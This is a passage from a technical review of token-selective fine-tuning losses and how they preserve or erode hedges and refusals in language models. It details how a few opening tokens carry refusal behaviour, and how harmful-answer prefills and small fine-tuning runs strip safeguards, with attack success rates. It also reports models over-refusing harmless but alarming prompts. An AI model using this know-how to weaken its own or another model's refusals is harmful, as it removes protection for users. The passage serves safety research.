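### Hedges and branching words

Most of the evidence on hedges comes from maths. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a form of distillation in *Finding the Evidence* in which the student model writes a solution and the teacher model scores each token. In 200 solutions by a student with 1.5 billion parameters, the high-entropy positions were mostly connectives and branching words, where the reasoning could go in several directions. The steps in between had low entropy, even when the student wrote a wrong value.

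This suggests that keeping the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy would also keep some expressions of doubt. The researchers align one of the paper's word classes with the high-entropy positions. That class includes "wait", "actually" and "however", but also "therefore", "first" and "assume", so the result can't show that expressions of doubt have high entropy on their own. It is even weaker evidence about a sentence such as "I'm not certain of this date" in an answer to a user.

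In the same study, selection by entropy almost never picked tokens where the student was confident and the teacher strongly disagreed. This omission probably matters more for hedging. The selected tokens accounted for 39.1% of the total size of the teacher's corrections, barely more than the 35.9% from random selection. When Xiao and colleagues added tokens that were closely related to the high-entropy ones and on which the teacher disagreed, the share rose to 75.8%, and average maths accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points over entropy selection alone.

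The top-20% rule could easily miss an overconfident claim. Suppose the student writes "was built in 1840" with high confidence, where the teacher would have written "was probably built". The student's entropy is low at the position where the hedge belongs, so the rule discards the teacher's correction. The rule is most likely to preserve hedges where the student is already uncertain.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, measured the probability and entropy of "wait" and "alternatively". They fine-tuned several models on 800 maths solutions that averaged 77 uses of "wait" each. Some models improved quickly, by up to 2.6 times on a competition test, while others got much worse. In the models that improved, the two words had low probability and high entropy compared with other tokens. In the models that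 got worse, the words were so unlikely that the researchers describe them as outside the model's support, the range of tokens it would realistically produce.

In the successful models, DFT would therefore give these words little weight, while EAFT would give them a lot. In the other models, DFT would almost ignore them. The evidence on such words is mixed, however. One reinforcement-learning experiment found "perhaps" and "wait" among low-probability tokens but not among high-entropy ones.

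### A worked example

Suppose a user asks when a bridge was built, and the training response is "It probably dates from 1840." Another user makes a harmful request, and the training response begins "Sorry, but I can't help with that."

Take the word "probably", and suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.02. Its loss is −log 0.02, or 3.91. If its entropy is 2.40 and its loss under a reference model is 1.61, the rules give these results:

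- **SFT:** the weight is 1 and the push is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.
- **DFT:** the weight is 0.02 and the push is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.
- **EAFT:** the weight is 2.40 / 3.00 = 0.80 and the push is 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.78.
- **Excess loss:** the score is 3.91 − 1.61 = 2.30.
- **Top 20% by entropy:** the token stays in the loss if 2.40 is above the cut-off.

The table shows the same calculation for other tokens and models. The calculation assumes that the excess-loss rule keeps tokens scoring above 0.1, and that the top 20% by entropy are those above 1.0. A token that either rule keeps gets the same push as under SFT.

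| Token and situation | Probability | Entropy | Reference loss | SFT push | DFT push | EAFT push | Excess loss | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably", model unsure how to continue | 0.02 | 2.40 | 1.61 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.78 | 2.30, keep | keep |
| "probably", model confident in "was" | 0.02 | 0.23 | 1.61 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.075 | 2.30, keep | drop |
| "1840" | 0.30 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.00, drop | keep |
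| "Sorry", model doesn't yet refuse | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.083 | 4.09, keep | drop |
| "can't", later in the same refusal | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.013 | 0.00, drop | drop |
| "Sorry", model already refuses | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.004 | 0.00, drop | drop |

SFT trains the hedge more strongly than the date, but DFT trains the date about eleven times as strongly as the hedge, so the model could learn the claim without the hedge.

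EAFT gives the hedge most of the training signal it gets in SFT if the model is unsure how to continue, but only about a tenth as much if the model is confident in "was". An overconfident model is more likely to be in the second case, so EAFT would teach hedging least where it is most needed.

The excess-loss rule keeps "probably" in both cases, but only because the reference model gives it a probability of 0.20. A reference model trained on text that rarely hedges might give it 0.01. Its loss on the word would then be 4.61 and the excess loss −0.70, so the rule would drop the word.

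How a loss treats the refusal token "Sorry" can depend on whether the model already refuses. Excess loss keeps the token while the model doesn't refuse and drops it once the model does. DFT instead trains on it about five times as strongly after the model has learned to refuse as before. EAFT gives it a weight of 0.083 in both cases, because the model is equally confident whether it is about to comply or refuse.

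This version of the refusal assumes a model that puts most of its probability on complying, as a helpful assistant without safety training might. A base model may spread its probability over many possible openings. If its entropy at the first token were 2.40 instead of 0.25, EAFT would give "Sorry" a push of about 0.79, and the top-20% rule would keep it.

For the model that doesn't yet refuse, DFT pushes "can't" nine times as hard as "Sorry", so it mainly trains the model to continue a refusal rather than start one.

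### Why the average loss would not reveal the damage

Refusal openings are so rare in a large dataset that a selection rule could remove all of them without any obvious sign. A dataset of 100,000 responses with 300 tokens each has 30 million tokens. If 2% of the responses are refusals and each has a five-token opening, the openings total 10,000 tokens, or 0.033% of the dataset. A rule that drops 40% of tokens removes 12 million, which is 1,200 times the number in all the openings combined.

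Even a complete failure to learn or retain caveats, hedges and refusals would barely affect the average loss. Suppose the probability of the first token in each of 2,000 refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.01. The loss on each of those tokens would rise by about 4.55. Averaged over 30 million tokens, that is an increase of 0.0003, enough to move an average loss of 0.5000 to 0.5003, even though the model would almost never start a refusal.

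A random 40% cut would be much less dangerous. It would also drop about 40% of the opening tokens, but it would remove all five tokens of a given opening only about 1% of the time, and the remaining examples would still teach the model how to refuse. Refusal openings resemble one another, so a selection rule that scores one as low-signal will probably do the same to most of the others.

The share depends on the data. In the safety examples that Kim and Kim used, refusal statements averaged 89 characters, or roughly 20 tokens, which would raise the share to about 0.13%. Safety examples also made up one-fifth of their training mixture, far more than the 2% assumed here. And the argument doesn't apply to expressions of doubt in reasoning traces, where a word such as "wait" can appear dozens of times in one response.

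### What each rule probably does

The predictions in the table below are inferences from the formulas and measurements, not results of training experiments. They are best supported for openings that a model has already learned, which several studies found highly predictable. The predictions for caveats are the weakest, because the only relevant measurements are the base-model ranks and those for a word group that mixes warnings with refusals. "Push" refers to the push on the first word of the phrase.

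| Rule | Hedge the model rarely uses | Caveat the model rarely adds | Refusal opening not yet learned | Refusal opening already learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Strong push | Strong push | Strong push | Small push that grows if the model starts to forget |
| DFT and TALR | Very weak push | Very weak push | Very weak push | Almost the same push as SFT at first, but little correction after severe forgetting |
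| EAFT | Strong push if the model is unsure how to continue, weak if it is confident in a flat statement | Strong push if the model is unsure what comes next, weak if it is confident the answer is complete | Strong push if the model is unsure how to begin, weak if it is confident it should comply | Very small push, with limited correction after forgetting |
| Excess loss, with a reference model that uses the wording | Full push | Full push | Full push | No push at first; it returns after forgetting if the method rescores tokens against a fixed reference |
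| Excess loss, with a reference model that rarely uses the wording | No push | No push | No push | No push, even after considerable forgetting |
| Top 20% by entropy | Full push only if the model is unsure | Full push only if the model is unsure | Full push only if the model is unsure how to begin | No push unless the model becomes unsure again |

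## Why do refusals depend so heavily on their first few tokens?

Losing the start of a refusal does so much damage because safety training changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a response, which is just enough to produce a basic refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

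### Where safety training changes the model

Qi and colleagues compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. They paired each instruction x with a harmful answer y written by another model, then computed at every position k

KL(chat model's prediction given x and y₁…yₖ₋₁ ‖ base model's prediction given the same text).

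A large divergence means safety training changed the prediction at that point. For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

A model can look safe in ordinary tests even if safety training changed only the first few tokens of its answers. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first probability to zero, the product is zero even if the second stays at 1.

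The researchers then tested how much of a chat model's safety they could reproduce with a refusal phrase alone. They started the base models' responses with such a phrase and let the models continue freely. The table shows the share of responses that a GPT-4 judge gave its highest harmfulness rating.

| Start of the response | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed start | 68.6% | 85.4% |
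| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions scored 0% and 2.1% with no fixed start. So the base models could already continue a refusal but lacked the tendency to begin one. The chat models had acquired that tendency, and they began their refusals with very uniform wording. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses on this benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

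### Why training takes this shortcut

Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training data never shows a model how to stop partway through a harmful answer, because people who write example refusals refuse from the start. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so there is almost no harmful text later in the answer for the reward to penalise.

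*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. Across 256 refusals, the probability that two Llama base models gave each token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. The upward push on a token with probability p is 1 − p, so later tokens contribute less to training than the unlikely tokens at the start.

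They also prove a stronger result for an idealised case. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. With ε = 0.01 the limit is 0.14C. With the measured probabilities of around 0.5 it is about C, which is too loose to show that the gradient is small. The data therefore supports only the weaker claim that early tokens carry more of the training signal.

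### Fine-tuning changes the same positions first

Later fine-tuning can undo refusals quickly for the same reason. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss, the gradients and the drift from the original model were all largest at the first few token positions. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps.

Fine-tuning the model on ordinary data had a milder effect with the same pattern. The two datasets were SQL Create Context, for turning questions into database queries, and Samsum, which consists of dialogues to summarise. After ten steps, the harmful response rate was 13.6% with SQL Create Context and 22.1% with Samsum. After more than 600 steps, the rates were 14.9% and 25.5%, so nearly all the damage came in the first ten steps.

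The probable cause is that the chat model assigns high probability to an opening like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new data starts directly with the answer. The first tokens are therefore confident conflicts with very large gradients. Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting updates also disturb refusals, which begin at the same positions.

### Training on recovery

To make safety training reach past the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 safety examples. Half the time the response began with a refusal, and otherwise it began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. They also trained on ordinary instructions with the model's own original answers, to preserve its general behaviour.

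When 40 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the model went on to give a harmful response 57.0% of the time before this training and 4.5% of the time afterwards. Success rates for two other kinds of attack also fell, by between half and nearly all of their original value. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Recovery training also made refusals more durable under ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Samsum, the recovery-trained model's harmful response rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original chat model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it was still 55.2%, compared with 88.9%.

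### Constraining the first five tokens

The other remedy is a loss that limits how far fine-tuning can move the early predictions. With σ as the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the loss is

−Σ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(pₜ / pₜ,chat)),

where pₜ is the token's probability under the model in training and pₜ,chat its probability under the original chat model. The gradient is that of SFT multiplied by the weight

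wₜ = 2 / (1 + (pₜ / pₜ,chat)^βₜ).

The weight is 1 at the start of fine-tuning and shrinks as the model becomes more likely to produce the training token. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token becomes ten times as likely as it was at the start, its weight falls to 0.02 when β is 2, but only to 0.89 when β is 0.1.

This is itself a selective loss, and it reverses the logic of ssToken, which favours tokens whose probability has risen during fine-tuning.

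For each setting, the table shows two separate fine-tuning runs of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one on harmful examples and one on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Before fine-tuning, the model had a harmful response rate of 1.5% and a maths accuracy of 25.5%.

| Loss | Harmful responses after harmful fine-tuning | Accuracy after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Strong constraint on the first five tokens, weak afterwards | 4.6% | 37.4% |
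| Weak constraint throughout (β = 0.1) | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Medium constraint throughout (β = 0.5) | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| Strong constraint throughout (β = 2) | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Constraining five positions gave almost as much protection as strongly constraining every position, and the model could still learn maths. This comparison is the study's best causal evidence that those five positions matter, because only the positions constrained differ.

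For ordinary data, however, much of the benefit came from raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The constrained runs included this warm-up because the constraint has no effect until the model has moved from its starting point. On Samsum, SFT with warm-up alone gave a harmful response rate of 3.8%, close to the 3.2% with both warm-up and the constraint. The constraint without warm-up gave 23.1%, no better than plain SFT. Against harmful fine-tuning, by contrast, warm-up alone did not help (89.4%), the constraint alone reduced the rate to 29.1%, and the two together reduced it to 4.6%.

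### What this implies for a selective loss

In the test on base models, starting responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" closed 97% of the gap in harmful responses between the Llama base and chat models. The phrase is about seven tokens long, and one Llama refusal that Qi and colleagues quote has 325. As a rough estimate, then, roughly 2% of the tokens account for nearly all of the behaviour.

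If a selection rule masks the opening and keeps the other 98% of the refusal, it drops few tokens but discards most of what the model could have learned from the example. The 97% is an illustration rather than a prediction, because supplying a phrase is not the same as training on it.

When the training data contains no refusals, masking the first five tokens might instead protect refusal behaviour, because the first tokens of ordinary answers cause the large updates that disturb it.

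Selective losses could also cancel the benefit of training on recovery examples, in which a refusal interrupts a harmful sentence. The model assigns extremely low probability to such a refusal, so DFT would almost ignore its first token. EAFT would do the same if the model is confident about how the sentence continues. None of these studies tested selective losses on recovery examples, so this prediction is inferred from the formulas.

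All this evidence concerns refusals. Caveats often come at the end of an answer and hedges in the middle of a sentence, so protecting the first five positions of a response would do little to preserve either.

### Safety information that ordinary generation does not use

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether models can still refuse partway through a harmful answer. It gave models the beginnings of harmful answers, at different lengths, and checked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. When the models were given 25 tokens of a harmful answer, refusal rates on one benchmark fell from almost 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The test detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so it may have missed some that were worded differently.

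Recovery training made refusals more likely after long runs of harmful tokens, but the refusal rate still fell as the runs got longer. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused 0% to 1.3% of the time across four benchmarks, while a version with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time.

The models still had usable information about harm at these depths. A chat model's input contains a marker that opens the assistant's turn. When Zhang and colleagues inserted this marker again 500 tokens into a harmful answer, the ordinary Gemma model refused in 79% to 94% of cases. A linear classifier applied to the model's internal state at the inserted marker detected at least 99.7% of the harmful answers. The same kind of classifier did worse on the state at the last ordinary token.

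The classifier result could just mean that the text is easy to recognise as harmful. The return of refusals is stronger evidence, because the researchers changed no parameters and trained no classifier for that test. They argue that safety training ties refusal to the marker because refusals in the training data come directly after it.

That makes the first token even more important for a selective loss. The model predicts this token from its internal state at the end of the marker, so the loss on the token is the most direct training signal for that state. Masking the token probably weakens the link between recognising harm and refusing, even if the model can still recognise harm.

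### Suppressing harmful text at positions 20 to 100

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried to deepen safety training by changing the order of the examples. Their method uses Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), sorting the response pairs from easy to hard, training in three stages and updating the reference model after each stage. They ran their experiments on versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without their original safety behaviour.

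For each token of 200 unsafe responses, the researchers measured suppression, which is the log of the token's probability before training minus the log of its probability afterwards. Over positions 20 to 100, mean suppression across the three models was 3.3 with standard DPO, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with the new method, which makes it about 8,100 times less likely.

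Even standard DPO therefore affected the model well beyond the first few tokens of a response. Its loss covers the whole rejected response, so it lowers the probability of harmful tokens at every position, whereas SFT on ordinary refusals never trains on harmful tokens. A selective version of DPO that kept only the early tokens of rejected responses might lose this effect on later tokens.

However, suppressing particular texts may not make the model robust, because it may avoid one harmful wording and produce another. Updating the reference model also lets training move further from the starting point, which could explain some of the larger figure. When a harmful answer had already begun, the new method lowered the rate of harmful completions from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen, but only from 41.6% to 29.1% for LLaMA.

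### Refusing without a stock opening

Refusals depend on a fixed phrase partly because of how people write safety examples. Kim and Kim also moved the refusal statement to different places in their safety examples, changing the rest as little as possible. Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 40% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts when the statement came first, and with 52% to 60% when it came in the middle or at the end. Compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 4%.

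Even an opening that doesn't express a refusal can reduce compliance with harmless prompts. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every safety rationale, compliance with these prompts was about 45%, well below the rate for rationales alone. Apparently, surface features of a prompt can trigger a fixed phrase that appears only in safety examples, and that phrase then leads to a refusal. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 different wordings weakened the effect but did not remove it.

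Models trained on rationales alone were about as robust as those trained on full refusals. Across four sets of adversarial prompts, Llama complied with 20% of harmful requests after rationale-only training and 21% after training on full refusals.

This suggests that varied refusals are safer than uniform ones under a selective loss, because a selection rule is less likely to drop all of their different openings. The start of the response still matters, since the model must begin by either explaining the danger or complying.

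### Is depth in tokens the right measure?

Counting tokens from the start is a crude way to find the word that makes a response a refusal. In ten sample refusals in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), the third token was "sorry" and the seventh was the decisive word, such as "cannot". A five-token window would include the apology but miss the refusal.

Whether a reasoning model refuses can be largely settled long before any refusal wording appears. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained linear classifiers on four models' internal states at the first token of the reasoning trace in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. The classifiers predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with a score of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first word was a far worse predictor, mostly near chance. Repeated continuations from the first 20% of a trace nearly always ended in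 the same decision. For such models, the loss on early reasoning tokens may matter more for refusals than the loss on "I can't" in the answer.

Diffusion language models fill in a whole response over many steps instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports that tokens fixed in the earliest steps affect safety most, with the effect fading in later steps. In both kinds of model, safety seems to depend on how early the model commits to an answer. Ordinary models usually commit within the first few positions, but training can change that. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before it decides, and the trained model then diverges most from the untrained version around the decision instead of at the first token.

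A long refusal does not guarantee a safe ending. Lyu and colleagues found that attacks could turn a response harmful after it had begun as a refusal, and that training a model to recover near the start of a response gave much weaker protection at later positions. They argue that a model should be able to return to a refusal from any point in a response. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats refusal as an absorbing state, which a model never leaves once it enters. That is a reasonable goal, but it does not describe current models well.

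Depth can also refer to the model's internals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared SFT, SFT with safety reasoning and a form of preference optimisation on three models. No single method spread refusal across many internal components while also preserving general ability and allowing small targeted corrections.

Durability under further training is a separate property, and the one that a selective loss most directly puts at risk. Zhang and colleagues' Gemma model with recovery training refused about 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions reduced that to about 10%.

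## Does dropping tokens in supervised fine-tuning weaken refusals or protect them?

Dropping tokens can weaken refusals or protect them, depending on what the training text teaches. If the text trains a model to answer a request that it now refuses, dropping the opening tokens protects the refusal. But dropping them can also stop a model from learning a new refusal that the text is meant to teach. Nearly all the experiments so far have tested whether dropping tokens protects existing refusals.

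### Harmless data can erode refusals

A safety-trained model can lose refusals even when nobody tries to remove them. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the school maths problems in GSM8K. Afterwards, attacks with harmful prompts succeeded 34% to 39% of the time across three benchmarks. Fine-tuning on medical exam questions or general instructions gave rates between 33% and 40%.

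In one run of 1,000 training steps, attack success against the same model rose from 7% to 41%. Over those steps, the model's internal states on harmful prompts drifted away from the directions associated with refusal, and a similarity score fell from 0.91 to 0.63. The RefusalGuard method penalises changes along those directions. With it, attack success after maths training was 4% to 5%, and maths accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 81.0% without it.

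These rates probably overstate the harm. In Asif and Amiri's results, attack success always equals one minus the refusal rate, so any answer that isn't a refusal counts as a success. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on Alpaca complied with harmful prompts more often than they gave harmful answers, so some of their non-refusals were safe. Asif and Amiri's measures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their protected Llama model refused 96.5% of the prompts on one benchmark, yet 24% of its responses received a harmfulness rating at or near the maximum.

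Other studies found different amounts of damage from harmless data. In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, Bach and Tran (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, and harmful responses rose from 0% to between 24% and 32%, depending on how many parameters they trained. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news stories by topic, and attack success barely changed, going from 7% to 8% on one benchmark and from 3% to 2.5% on another.

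Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Safety Offset Learning*. They argue that the risk depends on which behaviour the training replaces, as well as on whether the data is harmful. They tested this with four versions of 100 harmless training examples. The answers were the same in all four, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was more inclined to refuse the prompts in some versions than in others. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each version and rated each copy's responses to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

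| Training prompts the model refused beforehand | Average harmfulness after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original prompts barely changed the score, which went from 1.01 to 1.00. So teaching the model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse made it more willing to answer harmful ones. Each version was trained only once, but the scores rise steadily. In other experiments, the effect was small when the model could fit the new answers from a superficial cue in the prompts.

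This could explain why the news data did so little damage, since a model has no reason to refuse to sort news stories. It doesn't explain the maths result, because models rarely refuse school maths either. A better candidate for that result is Qi and colleagues' suggestion that large updates to the opening tokens of ordinary answers also disturb refusals.

### Masking the first five tokens

If the damage begins at the opening tokens, an obvious remedy is to leave them out of the loss. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, tried this after measuring where fine-tuning moves a safe model. They compared the fine-tuned model's prediction at each response token with the predictions of two others: the original safe model and a "safety-degraded" copy that they had trained on harmful answers. The measure was

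ΔKL = KL(fine-tuned ‖ safe) − KL(fine-tuned ‖ degraded).

A rise in ΔKL means the prediction has moved away from the safe model and towards the degraded one. The largest rises were in the first few tokens, where the model switched from openings such as "I cannot assist you" to agreeing to help. ΔKL also rose substantially for some later tokens, including ones that look harmless.

The researchers then masked the first five tokens of every response and trained on the rest. The resulting model gave safer responses than a model fine-tuned on all tokens on HEx-PHI, the benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, but worse responses on SlimOrca, a set of general instructions and answers. This is direct evidence that a selective loss can protect refusals.

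Quality drops because many SlimOrca answers are short, so masking the first five tokens removes much or all of the answer from the loss. For example, one response begins "D: advise people about safe driving", and the mask removes the letter of the correct option.

### Choosing tokens with a harmful reference model

A better rule would drop the openings that agree to harmful requests and keep the openings that answer ordinary questions. Li and colleagues designed one called TOSS, which works in four steps:

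1. Train a copy of the safe model on harmful requests with harmful answers. This is the safety-degraded model.
2. Train another copy on a small sample of good general answers. This is the utility model.
3. Score every response token in the new dataset as log(p_degraded / p_utility).
4. Rank the tokens across the whole dataset, mask the top 10%, and fine-tune the safe model on the rest.

Suppose a training response to a harmful request begins with "Sure". If the degraded model gives that token a probability of 0.60 and the utility model gives it 0.05, the score is log 12, or about 2.5, and the rule will probably drop it. If the response instead begins with "Sorry", and the degraded model gives that token 0.02 and the utility model 0.50, the score is about −3.2 and the token stays in the loss.

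The formula has the same form as excess loss, which Rho-1 uses to keep tokens that a good reference model predicts well. TOSS uses it to drop tokens that a harmful reference model predicts well.

Li and colleagues tested TOSS on 90,000 SlimOrca examples mixed with 22,000 harmful requests and answers. They compared it with SFT, with dropping a random 10% of tokens, and with SEAL, an earlier method that drops whole examples. They also tested TOSS-Pro, which finds the examples with the highest-scoring tokens, adds them to the degraded model's training data, and retrains that model before the final selection.

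Every column in the table is for Llama-3-8B-Instruct except the last, which is for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The win rate is the share of SlimOrca prompts on which a GPT-4o judge preferred the model's response to the SFT model's.

| Training | Attack success, HEx-PHI | Harmfulness (1 to 5) | SlimOrca win rate | Attack success, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 87.0% | 4.18 | 50.0% | 87.6% |
| Random 10% dropped | 82.7% | 3.52 | 48.0% | 87.3% |
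| SEAL | 73.9% | 3.02 | 57.4% | 82.4% |
| TOSS | 54.5% | 2.72 | 68.4% | 58.8% |
| TOSS-Pro | 43.6% | 2.09 | 68.9% | 59.1% |

Dropping tokens at random barely changed the attack success rate, so the protection comes from which tokens TOSS drops. The remaining rates of 44% to 59% may overstate how often attacks succeed, because they come from a search for refusal phrases, which can miss safe responses. One TOSS-trained model answered a request about lacing food with drugs by saying "Oh no, little one! It's not a good idea", then suggested healthy food and games. A phrase search could easily count that as a successful attack.

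Ranking tokens across the whole dataset gave far better safety results than dropping a fixed share of every response. The dataset-wide ranking removed a much larger share of tokens from harmful examples than from harmless ones, many of which lost almost none. Dropping a fixed share left many harmful tokens in the harmful responses.

The method also depends on the quality of the degraded model. Li and colleagues trained three degraded models for Llama-2, on 1,300, 1,000 and 500 harmful examples, and used each to select tokens. On HEx-PHI, the judge preferred the resulting models to the SFT model 69%, 56% and 44% of the time, so selective training with the 500-example model was less safe than training on all tokens. TOSS-Pro's retraining raised all three to about 74%.

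The degraded model can detect types of harm that were missing from its training data. In one test, that data contained no examples of privacy violations, but the new dataset did. Attack success on HEx-PHI was still lower with TOSS (53.0%) than with SFT (87.6%).

TOSS improved safety much less when the training data was harmless. The researchers tested it on SlimOrca plus some harmless examples known to weaken safety, and the judge preferred the TOSS model's responses to the SFT model's only 56% and 58% of the time on the two safety tests. Most of the benefit in the main experiment therefore probably came from dropping parts of the harmful answers.

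### Fifty common words

PACT, a method by Wang, Shi and colleagues, keeps every response token in the loss. It adds a penalty when the model's predictions for 50 "safety tokens" differ from those of the original model.

To find these tokens, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to harmful questions. At each position, they gave the base model the same text and compared the two models' probabilities for every item in the vocabulary. An item's score is the average difference over all positions and responses:

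d(v) = average of [p_instruct(v) − p_base(v)].

The ten highest-scoring tokens were "I", "'m", the comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Most of these are ordinary words because the score is an average, so tokens that refusals use often rank higher. A word whose probability rises by 0.5 at one position in twenty scores 0.025, while one whose probability rises by 0.9 at one position in a thousand scores only 0.0009, even if it is a much clearer sign of refusal. The list therefore shows how one model phrases its refusals, and some of its words, such as "I" and "can", could just as easily begin an offer to help.

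Wang, Shi and colleagues then changed the logits of these tokens while a model was generating text, and measured how often attacks succeeded on the benchmark JailbreakBench. They boosted a token by adding 5 to its logit, which multiplies its odds by about 150, and suppressed a token by setting its logit so low that the model could never produce it.

| Change | Safety tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
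| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Boost | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Suppress | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Boosting the 50 tokens almost eliminated successful attacks, but banning them raised the attack success rate by only 8 points. The tokens seem to be sufficient for a refusal but not necessary. When the model could use none of them, 58.5% of attacks still failed, although the researchers conclude that a model without these tokens fails to refuse using different words.

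This result warrants caution for two reasons. First, the model was probably the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, since the paper calls it by that name and the instruct version's attack success on the same benchmark was only 3%. A base model has fewer learned refusals to lose, so suppression might do more damage to a safety-trained one. Second, a model that can't write a comma, "or" or "can" may produce garbled text, which a judge might not rate as harmful. The same could be true of a model pushed towards "I" at every step.

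Even so, the small effect of suppression suggests that a model that can already refuse doesn't need its stock wording to do so. Masking that wording is also a much weaker intervention than banning it, because the model can still use the words. The suppression result fits Kim and Kim's finding that models trained on rationales alone refused nearly as many harmful prompts, but it is not evidence that a model could learn to refuse if the loss excluded the start of every refusal.

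### The weighted penalty

At each position of a training answer, PACT takes the original model's probabilities for the 50 tokens, multiplies each by its score and rescales them to add up to 1:

target(v) = p_original(v) · d(v) / Σ p_original(u) · d(u).

The full loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus 3 × KL(target ‖ model in training), where the KL term covers only the 50 tokens. PACT constrains these vocabulary items at every position, including the many where the training text contains some other word, whereas a mask selects positions in the training text.

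The weighting shifts the penalty's target from the original predictions toward tokens with higher scores. Suppose the original model gives "I" a probability of 0.30 and "but" 0.10, and the score of "I" is four times as high. "I" then has 75% of their combined probability in the original model but 92% in the target. This shift may be one reason why some PACT models ended up safer than the originals.

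PACT also corrects for harmful training text. Even the original model becomes less likely to refuse once it is given the start of a harmful answer, so its predictions become a poor guide. PACT therefore mixes in the predictions that the original model makes without the prompt, mostly near the start of the answer.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones. The table compares PACT with SFT and with Qi and colleagues' constrained early-token loss. It reports attack success on HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts.

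| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Attack success after GSM8K | News accuracy | Attack success after news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6% | 7.0% | 83.2% | 7.0% |
| SFT | 81.7% | 94.5% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Constrained early tokens | 56.0% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 45.5% |
| PACT | 80.9% | 29.5% | 89.1% | 13.5% |

PACT was the safest of the three by a wide margin, with little loss of accuracy. But the choice of 50 tokens explains only a small part of the safety gain. On the news data, the attack success rate was 73.0% with a penalty on the whole vocabulary and 69.0% with the penalty limited to the safety tokens. Weighting the tokens lowered the rate to 51.5%, and adding the predictions made without the prompt lowered it to 10.5%. On another benchmark, limiting the penalty to the safety tokens helped more, lowering the rate from 36.7% to 25.9%.

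### Holding one word in place

Bach and Tran use an even smaller set of words. They took "I", "cannot" and "can't" from typical refusals, and penalised the squared change in each word's logit:

λ × average over positions of Σ (logit_original − logit_now)²,

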